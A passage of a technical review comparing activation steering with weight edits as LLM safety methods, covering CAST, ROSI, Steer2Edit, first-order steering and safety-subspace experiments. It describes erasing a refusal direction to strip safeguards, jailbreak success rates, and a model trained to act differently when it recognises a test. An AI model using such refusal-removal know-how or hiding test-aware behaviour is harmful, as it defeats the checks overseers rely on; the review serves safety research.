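Lee and colleagues built their refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each combined with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset. They extracted both vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, instead of using a difference in means. They then searched for the best layer and threshold,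 and for whether to steer when the similarity was above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the system checked layer 7 and steered when the similarity was below 0.048.

They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table shows the share of each set that three of their models refused.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
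|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose developer had trained it for safety, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST got its results without changing any weights. However, the harmless prompts were easy everyday tasks, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and they came from the same dataset as the harmless examples that Lee and colleagues used to build the condition vector. Some of the difference in CAST's refusal rates could therefore come from differences in style between the datasets. A question about how to dispose of old ammunition safely would be a harder test, and the evidence for RESTA, LSSF and EnchTable also lacks harder tests of this kind.

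A developer can also combine conditions into rules. Lee and colleagues made separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. They could make a model refuse hate speech or legal questions while answering other prompts, and they could reverse the check to build an assistant that answered only health questions. The reversed check also blocked subjects outside the training set, such as gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject differed clearly from the others, as when restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere with each other.

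### Steering as a form of adaptation

By 2026, steering was no longer mainly a tool for studying models. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of major language-processing and machine-learning conferences for the word "steer" and found 188 matching papers from 2025, up from 3 in 2020. They argue that steering is a way of adapting a model, like fine-tuning and prompting. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes behaviour to meet new requirements, whether it works through the weights, the prompt or the activations. They compare the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations to a path through it, so that fine-tuning changes the landscape for everyone while steering changes one path.

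They rate each method on eight criteria, according to what the literature reports. The steering column below covers vectors computed from differences in activations.

| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Generalisation | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| Few side effects | Weak | Mixed | Strong |
| Low computing cost | Weak | Strong | Strong |
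| Little data needed | Weak | Mixed | Strong |
| Can combine several changes | Weak | Strong | Mixed |
| Ease of use | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Easy to undo | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Ostermann and colleagues call these ratings indicative, but their evidence that steering needs little data is convincing. Activation addition can work with two prompts, and they cite findings that performance levels off at roughly 80 to 100 pairs. The data can also be less dangerous. Arditi and colleagues needed harmful questions but no harmful answers, whereas making a safety vector for a weight edit involves training a model to answer such questions.

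Another advantage of steering is that developers can adjust its strength without making another copy of the model. A company could steer strongly towards refusal on a public website, weakly for verified security researchers and not at all in internal tests. A weight edit also has adjustable strength, but each setting produces another multi-gigabyte file unless the developer keeps the edit as a separate LoRA module.

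A developer who kept the earlier checkpoint can undo full fine-tuning by loading it, although Ostermann and colleagues write that undoing it means retraining from the base model. Their table also gives LoRA the same rating for reversibility as steering. But steering can change the model's behaviour in the middle of an answer, as CAST does when its check succeeds on text the model has just generated.

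Steering also suits models that change often. A vector from an old version may not fit a new one, but computing a replacement only requires rerunning the example prompts. Panickssery and colleagues could generate a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The developer would still need to recheck which layer to steer and how strongly, which probably takes longer than computing the vector. Sometimes the old vector still works. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and a vector from the model before that training still suppressed the difference.

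### Anthropic's use of steering

At least one leading developer has announced steering as a safeguard in a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, originally described a plan to make Fable 5 less effective when people wanted help building competing frontier models. Anthropic planned to do this through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison, 2026), without telling the user, although its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity were visible.

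*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi's commentary on the system card, reports that the plan drew heavy criticism and that Anthropic dropped the hidden measures within 48 hours. Users whose requests trigger the check now see that an older model, Opus 4.8, is answering. Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards. The episode shows that a major laboratory considered steering practical enough for a commercial model, but it provides no evidence of how well the vectors worked. Steering's flexibility is also a drawback, because a company can change how its model treats some users without changing the model's name or weights.

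Anthropic has also used steering in safety testing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses experiments that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is in a test. This avoids most of the practical objections to steering, because the developer itself runs the model and needs the vector only for the test.

### Running costs and released weights

Steering adds little computation, even with CAST's check. A long system prompt can add more, because the model has to process the extra tokens. The added code is a bigger concern. Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge that steering currently depends on custom code and manual tuning, and they call for libraries of ready-made vectors and tested recipes for choosing layers. Until those exist, a bug that silently skips adding the vector would leave a service running an unprotected model.

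Steering protects only models that the developer hosts, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the steering code. To publish a steered model, a developer would have to write the vector into its weights, which is possible for simple interventions. Safety in the weights isn't secure after release either, because brief harmful training or suppressing one direction in the model's activations can remove much of it. A weight edit protects people who use the downloaded model unchanged, including those who never think about safety settings, but it won't stop a determined attacker.

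### Behaviours that steer poorly or backwards

A more serious objection is that steering sometimes does the opposite of what the developer wants. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality traits, sycophancy, truthfulness and attitudes that matter for AI risk. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and used its slope as their measure of steerability.

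Suppose that raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 increases the difference from 0.5 to 1.5 on one question but reduces it from 0.5 to 0.1 on another. The slopes are 1 and −0.4, with an average of 0.3. Because the average is positive, steering appears to work, even though it made the behaviour less likely on the second question. Tan and colleagues found such reversals in many datasets, and in several of them steering backfired on almost half of the questions. Earlier papers had mostly reported averages, which hid the problem.

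Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Models were often easier to steer towards the desired answer when it was "Yes" rather than "No", or when it had a particular letter. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and the yes-or-no answers in the examples, so balancing alone doesn't fix this. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. The order of behaviours from most to least steerable was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order), so poor steering seems to depend mostly on the behaviour or its dataset.

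Vectors held up better when the prompt changed. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, vectors that had worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, although less well on average. Transfer was weaker when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a drawback for safety, because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

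These results cast doubt on the "strong" rating for reliability that Ostermann and colleagues give. They base that rating on the papers that introduced activation addition and contrastive activation addition, and cite Tan and colleagues on generalisation rather than reliability. But Tan and colleagues found large variation even on questions of the same kind as those used to produce the vector, so "mixed" would be a fairer rating.

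Later work has made the failures easier to predict. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering is more reliable when the differences within the training pairs point in similar directions. In the toy example, the pairs differ by (3, 3) and (5, 3), and both differences have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their average, (4, 3). Pairs that differ by (8, 0) and (0, 6) would give the same steering vector, but it would represent them poorly, with similarities of only 0.8 and 0.6. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector. A developer can check both properties before steering the model.

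*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes another check, tested on 24 families of concepts. The check distinguishes concepts that a layer doesn't yet represent, which no method can steer there, from concepts it represents in a form that a difference in means can't use. A nonlinear method might still work for the second kind. In Gemma and OLMo, some concepts could be steered only at late layers, so a vector that fails at one layer may succeed at another.

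Raising the steering strength isn't a good remedy for failures. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the answer scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. The paper also tested vectors across datasets and found that, for six of seven target behaviours, the vector that most often moved answers in the right direction came from a different dataset. The best vector for short-sighted choices came from a dataset on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and was almost at right angles to the target's own vector. Such vectors may capture something more general than the behaviour they are labelled with, such as a tendency to agree.

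Refusal may be easier to steer than many of these behaviours. Arditi and colleagues could induce it in all 13 of their models, and CAST raised it substantially in the three models in the table. But with CAST, those models still didn't refuse between 9% and 17% of the harmful prompts in that test. Overall rates also don't show whether steering made the models less likely to refuse some of those prompts. To check, researchers would need to compare responses to the same prompts with and without the vector, as Tan and colleagues did for other behaviours.

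## The case that the two are largely one operation

Xu and colleagues describe weight edits and steering with one formula. Both change the same step of the computation, in which part of a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. After an edit, the output is

$$h = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,z + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Fine-tuning can change the matrix and the bias, LoRA changes only the matrix, and steering with a fixed vector changes only the bias. The edit as a whole adds $m_1\Delta W z + m_2\Delta b$ to the activation, and only the part with $\Delta W$ depends on the input.

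This follows from simple algebra for any edit to a single matrix. It is harder to establish whether a useful weight edit has a steering counterpart that does the same thing on every input, and vice versa.

### An exact match

Some steering methods can become weight edits without any approximation. Suppose a method strengthens whatever part of an activation already lies along a direction $d$ of length 1. It computes the projection $d^\top h$ and adds $a$ times that amount along $d$. If the activation comes out of a matrix, so that $h = Wz$, then

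$$h + a\,d\,(d^\top h) = Wz + a\,dd^\top Wz = (W + a\,dd^\top W)\,z$$

The last bracket contains no activations, so a developer can compute it once and save it as the new matrix. Glass, Tucker and colleagues did this with five models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). The result is embedded steering, an activation intervention rewritten as a permanent change to the weights.

For example, let $d = (1, 0)$ and $a = 0.5$. The old and new matrices are

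$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + a\,dd^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $z = (1, 1)$ originally gives (3, 3). Steering adds half of the first entry to itself, which gives (4.5, 3), and the new matrix produces the same output directly. The input $z = (-1, 1)$ originally gives (−1, 3), and both methods change this to (−1.5, 3).

Adding a constant offset of (1.5, 0) would also turn (3, 3) into (4.5, 3), but it would turn (−1, 3) into (0.5, 3), which the new matrix doesn't do. No matrix can reproduce the offset on every input, because every matrix maps zeros to zeros. A constant offset needs a bias term. This is why Glass and colleagues write that activation addition cannot go into the weights, while Xu and colleagues treat it as a change to the parameters. Whether the necessary bias terms already exist depends on the model. Llama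 models have none in the matrices that write to the residual stream, so a developer would have to add them.

The two kinds of steering also behave differently. A constant offset always pushes an activation in the same direction, but strengthening multiplies the existing value, so it makes a negative value more negative and leaves zero at zero. As Glass and colleagues point out, strengthening therefore can't produce a feature that is absent. If a jailbreak disguised a request so well that its activation had no projection onto the refusal direction, strengthening that direction would do nothing, while a constant offset might still trigger a refusal.

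With a negative $a$, the same formula weakens the direction, and $a = -1$ removes it. To remove a direction from the whole residual stream, a developer must edit every matrix that writes to the stream, usually the token embedding, the attention output matrices and the second matrix of each MLP. The stream then never contains the direction, because none of these matrices can write along it. In the five models, removing or weakening the refusal direction this way cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%.

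Strengthening a direction takes more care. The edited matrices scale each contribution to the stream once, but code that rescaled the whole stream after every layer would scale early contributions repeatedly. At $a = 0.5$, this repeated scaling would make the part that came from the embedding 58 times as large after ten layers. Even with weight edits, strengthening a direction for brief answers at a uniform $a = 1$ produced degenerate text in early tests by Glass and colleagues. They instead chose a separate strength for each layer, and the average length of answers to requests for a brief summary fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

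### Writing refusal into the weights

The obvious use for safety is to strengthen refusal permanently. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues propose rank-one safety injection, or ROSI. They compute a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, scale it to length 1, and edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

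Here $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction, $\alpha$ is the strength and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$.

This resembles the exact formula but isn't the same, because $\bar{w}^\top$ has replaced $d^\top W$. The product $\bar{w}^\top z$ is the average of all the entries in $Wz$, so ROSI pushes along the refusal direction by an amount that depends on the average entry of the output, whether or not that output has anything to do with refusal. In the example, the average row is (1, 2), and a strength of 0.5 turns $W$ into

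$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For $z = (1, 1)$ the output is again (4.5, 3). For $z = (-1, 1)$ it is (−0.5, 3), whose first coordinate lies between the −1.5 from strengthening and the 0.5 from a constant offset. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the edit as a small push towards refusal on an average input. The formula does not make the push larger for harmful requests, so if the model still answers harmless ones, that is probably because those requests start further from the point at which it refuses.

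They tested nine models with ordinary safety training on CatQA's harmful questions and on 512 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Five of the models came out as follows:

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, with ROSI | Harmless answered, before | Harmless answered, with ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
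| Yi-6B | 81.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% | 92.7% | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.4% |

ROSI clearly increased refusal in the models that had room to improve, and its side effects were small except in the smallest models. But as in the tests of CAST, the harmless instructions were easy ones from Alpaca, so this was a weak test of over-refusal. ROSI also made jailbreaks less successful but did not stop them all. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

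The choice of layers to edit also matters. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested ROSI on Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-3B, varying the number of layers edited. Editing only the layer that supplied the direction gave a modest improvement, and the refusal rate levelled off once the edit covered 30–40% of the layers, centred on that layer.

The method still depends on a direction in the activations. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried it on the Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. These models showed little difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, computed the direction, and then removed the prompt. The edit raised the share of harmful questions that the Dolphin model built on Qwen2.5-3B responded to safely from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they computed the direction without the system prompt,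 the edit lowered that share from 50.0% to 33.6%.

ROSI applies one strength throughout the edited layers. Sun, Yan and colleagues choose a separate strength for every attention head and MLP neuron in *Steer2Edit* (2026). They sort a model's own answers by whether these show the behaviour, and compute a separate steering vector $v$ for the attention part and the MLP part of each layer. Each component then receives an edit of the form $\Delta W = \lambda\,u\,k^\top$, which they work out in three steps:

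1. **Output direction, $u$.** The edit should change the component's output only along the steering vector, so $u$ has to be $v$ scaled to length 1.
2. **Input direction, $k$.** The edit should act most on the inputs that already make the component write along $v$. The choice that gives the highest correlation between the existing contribution and the added one is $W^\top v$, again scaled to length 1.
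3. **Magnitude, $\lambda$.** Each component gets a score $g$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and its average output. The edit reinforces components with high positive scores, suppresses those with strongly negative scores, and leaves the rest alone.

The rule for the magnitude is

$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho$ controls the overall size of the edit and $\alpha$, together with $\rho$, controls how many components it skips. With $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, scores of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4 give magnitudes of 0.5, 0 and −0.25.

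Multiplying the output and input directions together gives a multiple of $\hat{v}\hat{v}^\top W$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. This is the formula above, with a different $a$ for each component. Steer2Edit therefore has an exact equivalent in activation space, but it differs from the usual kind of steering, which adds $v$ itself. Sun and colleagues report that Steer2Edit balances refusal and ordinary accuracy better than direct steering does, so the two can't be the same operation, although both start from differences in activations.

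### Matching a fine-tuned layer

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once, with nonlinear functions between them, so it does much more than rescale one direction. Adila and colleagues asked what kind of steering could have the same effect, at least to first order. A first-order comparison keeps the effects that grow in proportion to a small change and ignores those that grow with its square.

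In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the MLP has three matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $m$ holds the activations of the neurons. A small shift $\Delta h$ in the input changes $W_g h$ by $W_g\Delta h$, while a small weight change $\Delta W_g$ changes it by $\Delta W_g h$. The same is true for $W_u$. Steering before the MLP can therefore imitate changes to these two matrices, to the extent that a single shift can reproduce both. It can't imitate a change to $W_d$, which adds the term $\Delta W_d\,m$.

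Suppose the MLP has one neuron, with an activation of 2, that writes the vector (3, 0), so the MLP adds (6, 0) to the residual stream. Steering the MLP's input could raise the activation to 2.1 and the output to (6.3, 0), but the second entry would stay at zero. Fine-tuning could change the vector the neuron writes to (3, 0.1), making the output (6, 0.2). Steering can match that only if it is applied after the MLP, by adding (0, 0.2).

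Adila and colleagues steer after the whole layer, once the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector there gives the same sum as adding it to the MLP's output. The location matters when the vector depends on the activation being steered. Just after the MLP, that activation contains only the MLP's output, which in their measurements accounted for 40–70% of the size of the layer's full output. After the whole layer, it also contains what attention and earlier layers added.

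Their adapter has the form $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin trained matrices and $\phi$ is optional. They placed one after every layer and trained them on six tasks in commonsense reasoning, mathematics and the processing of long nested lists. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA, with roughly ten times as many parameters as the adapter, was 2.2 points below full fine-tuning on the smallest Llama model, but 0.8 points above it on Qwen 3 4B, where it also beat the adapter.

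This is strong evidence that changes to activations can do most of what fine-tuning does. But the adapter is a trained function of the activation, which differs greatly from the difference-in-means vectors that researchers use for refusal. Adila and colleagues also tried one trained fixed vector per layer, and its average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. None of the six tasks measures safety, and a method that can teach a model school mathematics could still fail to reproduce a fine-tuned model's refusals on unusual requests.

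When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and an activation adapter together without further constraint, the two learned nearly the same change. Training both therefore added little that a larger edit of one kind couldn't provide, as would be expected if weight changes and activation changes were completely interchangeable. Adila and colleagues then forced the adapter's output to stay at right angles to LoRA's, and this version scored best or tied for best in five of nine combinations of model and task.

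Combining weight edits with activation steering reportedly improved scores by up to 3.8 points. That matches the gap on a set of yes-or-no reading questions between the combined method, at 88.5%, and LoRA of rank 8, at 84.7%. But LoRA of rank 16 reached 88.4% there, with slightly more parameters than the combined method. The clearest improvements over every alternative were 0.6 points on GSM8K for Gemma and 0.5 points for Qwen. Combining the two therefore helps in some cases, but only slightly, which fits the view that they mostly do the same thing.

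### From task vectors to steering vectors

In *First-Order Steering* (2026), Kunda, Kurz and colleagues try the opposite conversion, from fine-tuned LoRA updates to steering vectors with the same effect. This could be useful because task vectors combine better than steering vectors usually do.

They multiply the weight update by a strength $s$ and treat a layer's activation as a function of $s$. For input $x$, a Taylor expansion uses the activation's value and slope at $s = 0$ to give a straight-line approximation, as in EnchTable's training:

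$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

The slope is a direction in activation space, so adding $s$ times the slope is a form of steering. Because the slope depends on the input, Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one fixed steering vector for each behaviour.

Both steps introduce errors. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two weights, each equal to 1, and the update adds $s/2$ to both. The output is

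$$h(s) = \left(1 + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2$$

which has a slope of 1 at $s = 0$, so the estimate is $1 + s$. At $s = 0.2$ the estimate is 1.20 and the true value is 1.21. At $s = 1$, the full update, they are 2.00 and 2.25. The error is $s^2/4$, so making the edit five times stronger makes the error 25 times larger. Kunda and colleagues prove a general bound with the same form: half the largest second derivative (a measure of how fast the slope changes), multiplied by $s^2$.

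Averaging causes the other error. If the input is $x$ instead of 1, the slope is $x$. For inputs of 1 and 3 the average slope is 2, so at $s = 0.2$ the steering vector adds 0.4 to both, although the right amounts are about 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging to keep these errors small. It combines LoRA updates, adding trained correction terms and penalising rapid changes in the slope. They trained updates for three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then steered three models towards every combination of these styles and used classifiers to check whether each requested style appeared. With steering at a single layer, their method succeeded 46.4% of the time on average. The best of five other steering methods reached 30.3%, and contrastive activation addition reached 27.4%.

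The more relevant comparison is with the weight edits that the vectors approximate. The table shows average success rates with HeRD-Merging. The column for other steering lists results for the best competing method for each model.

| Model | Other steering, one layer | First-order steering, one layer | First-order steering, all layers | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
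| Mistral-7B | 39.2% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3% | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

The steering vectors, applied at every layer, kept most of the weight edit's effect in Qwen but lost about half of it in Mistral and Gemma. In Mistral, steering every layer worked worse than steering one. A first-order match therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector will reproduce a full-strength weight edit, even when the vector comes directly from that edit. These were tests of style, and Kunda and colleagues didn't test refusal.

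### Similar responses to stronger edits

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured preference and utility at each setting. Preference is how strongly the model favours an answer that shows a chosen concept over a matched answer that shows its opposite. Utility is how likely the model is to give either of these answers rather than something incoherent or off topic.

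Suppose the model gives the positive answer a probability of 0.03 and the negative one 0.01. Utility is 0.04, and the preference odds are 3 to 1. If a strong edit changes the probabilities to 0.0009 and 0.0001, the odds rise to 9 to 1, but utility falls to 0.001. The edit strengthens the model's preference for the concept but makes a sensible answer much less likely.

The curves for the three kinds of edit had similar shapes. The preference log-odds rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no edit and declined as the strength grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that training confines activations to a limited region, and that a strong edit of any kind pushes them outside it, where the later layers no longer work properly.

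This supports a common mechanism, but similar curves don't show that the edits have the same effect on individual prompts. Xu and colleagues also restricted the weight updates to the second MLP matrix of a single layer. That matrix's output is added directly to the residual stream, so changing it is about as close to steering as a weight edit can get. Fine-tuning a whole model might behave less like a steering vector.

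### Where the equivalence ends

Strength isn't the only limit. A safe model should respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, so the best push often depends on the input, and only some input-dependent pushes can go into a matrix. Zhu and Khalili worked out which ones in *WAQS* (2026). They train a curved classifier that scores how strongly an activation $x$ shows a concept, then steer along the slope of the score:

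$$x' = x + \alpha\,(2W_p x + w_p)$$

Here $W_p$ and $w_p$ come from the classifier. The update is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset). If $x$ is the output of a matrix $W$ with bias $b$, the update can be built into the weights by replacing $W$ with $(I + 2\alpha W_p)W$ and $b$ with $(I + 2\alpha W_p)b + \alpha w_p$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The edited model then steers each input differently without extra code.

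Zhu and Khalili prove that, for smooth scores, this works only if the score contains no powers higher than squares. With a more complicated score, software has to compute the push while the model runs. CAST's on-off check isn't affine either, so no edit to a single matrix and its bias can reproduce it exactly.

Making the push depend on the input can make a large difference. Zhu and Khalili's input-dependent push scored 20.4% on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, where the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Replacing it with its average over the training examples lowered the score to 13.5%, below the 18.8% for an ordinary difference in means. The advantage was smaller for refusal. Against three kinds of jailbreak, attack success rates were 9%, 4% and 1% with the input-dependent push, and 10%, 7.8% and 1% with a difference in means.

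The position of the edit also matters. The residual stream passes around each layer through the skip connection, which has no matrix to edit. Adding a fixed vector to a bias in one layer still puts it in the stream from there on. But rescaling the whole stream at one layer also changes what earlier layers wrote to it, and Zhu and Khalili note that this generally needs extra code. Glass and colleagues avoid the problem by editing every matrix that writes to the stream, so the edit can't start at a chosen layer.

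The skip connection also lets each kind of edit do things the other can't. Adila and colleagues prove this for a layer that outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ is what the MLP adds. Suppose $F(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer then leaves −1 unchanged and turns 1 into 2. A weight edit that multiplies the MLP's output by $w$ gives $x + wF(x)$, while steering that multiplies the whole stream by $\beta$ gives $\beta(x + F(x))$.

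| Edit | Output for −1 | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 2 |
| Weight edit, $w = 4$ | −1 | 5 |
| Steering, $\beta = 2$ | −2 | 4 |
| Both, $w = 0$ and $\beta = 2$ | −2 | 2 |

The weight edit cannot change the output for −1, because the MLP contributes nothing there. Steering can change it, but only by scaling both outputs by the same factor. Only the two together can change the output for −1 from −1 to −2 while leaving the output for 1 at 2. The proof covers edits to the output of one MLP and adapters that multiply the activation by a matrix. Fine-tuning the earlier layers or using a nonlinear adapter would remove some of these restrictions.

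## The case that neither space isolates safety

Weight edits and steering may both fail to change safety alone, even if they are the same operation, because a model may have no separate part for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in the weights and activations of five open models. They found no subspace that affected only safety, and concluded that methods relying on such a subspace are fundamentally limited.

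### Three meanings of linearity

Researchers often justify both kinds of edit by saying that models are roughly linear. That can mean any of three things:

- Effects scale, so doubling an edit doubles what it does.
- Effects add, so two edits for different purposes together do exactly what each does alone, summed.
- Safety has a subspace of its own, so some set of directions changes safe behaviour and nothing else.

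A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a model has two weights, and its refusal score is $w_1^2$ and its mathematics score is $w_2$. Each behaviour has its own weight, and the effects of editing the two weights add. But the effect on refusal doesn't scale, because raising $w_1$ from 0 to 2 has four times the effect of raising it from 0 to 1. If instead both scores equal $w_1 + w_2$, every effect scales and adds, but no edit can change refusal without changing mathematics by the same amount. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only whether safety has its own subspace, so their results don't show whether effects scale or add.

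### Training inside and outside the safety directions

They first computed the weight change that made a model safe, in two ways. In one, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of the aligned version its developer had released. In the other, they fine-tuned the base model themselves on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and subtracted the base weights from the result. They then used singular value decomposition, as LSSF does, to rank the main directions of each matrix in the change. The top $k$ directions formed the candidate safety subspace.

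Next they fine-tuned the safe model on new data and split each matrix of the resulting change, $\Delta$, into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{inside}} = U_kU_k^\top\Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{outside}} = \Delta - U_kU_k^\top\Delta$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, which span the candidate subspace. The inside part is the projection onto that subspace, and the outside part is the rest. Adding only one part back to the safe model shows that part's effect.

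Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the proposed safety subspace. The subspace held no more of the harmful change than of the mathematical one, although a subspace specific to safety should hold more. The share of each change's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's number of directions, as it did for random directions.

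The effect on behaviour was less uniform. The table shows results for the five aligned models when the subspace contained half of all possible directions. The random half consists of directions drawn from the same alignment change. Mathematics is measured by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by GPT-4o-mini's average rating of responses to AdvBench, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, strongest half | Maths, random half | Maths, full change | Harm, before | Harm, strongest half | Harm, random half | Harm, full change |
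|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% | 25% | 23% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% | 26% | 25% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% | 55% | 53% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% | 76% | 74% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.12 |

In every model, the strongest half kept more of both kinds of learning than the random half. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that models are sensitive to training in general along the strongest directions. Blocking these directions would hold back the learning of mathematics as well as harmful learning.

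The table doesn't show that harmful fine-tuning and mathematical learning depend equally on these directions. In Llama-2 7B, the strongest half kept 52% of the rise in harm, against 21% for the random half. For mathematics it kept 60% of the gain, against 50%, so the choice of directions mattered more for harm. The two smaller Qwen models show the same pattern, but it is barely present in Llama-3.2 1B and reversed in Qwen-2.5 7B. The accuracy differences are only one or two percentage points, so the pattern may be noise. The experiment is strong evidence against these candidates being pure safety subspaces, but it doesn't settle whether they matter somewhat more for safety than for arithmetic.

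Developers repairing a model usually face a mixture of harmful and useful training data, so the second experiment used data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics. Keeping only the outside part was meant to filter out the harm, but accuracy fell too. Removing the strongest directions worked worse than removing random ones, because it reduced harm at about the same rate but lowered accuracy more. The published table covers the inside part and also shows little separation between harm and accuracy. In Qwen-2.5 3B, the full change gave 73% accuracy and a harm score of 1.99, the strongest half gave 65% and 1.69, and the random half gave 64% and 1.62.

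Several checks support these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point across all the projections, and refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts stayed at 3–4% in one model and 5–6% in the other. General damage and over-refusal therefore don't explain the harm scores. The pattern also held for a model safety-trained with DPO, and when the researchers projected ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B one at a time.

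### Overlap between updates and between activations

Safety could still have a subspace somewhere other than in the strongest directions of the alignment change. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different weight changes with each other, using the score

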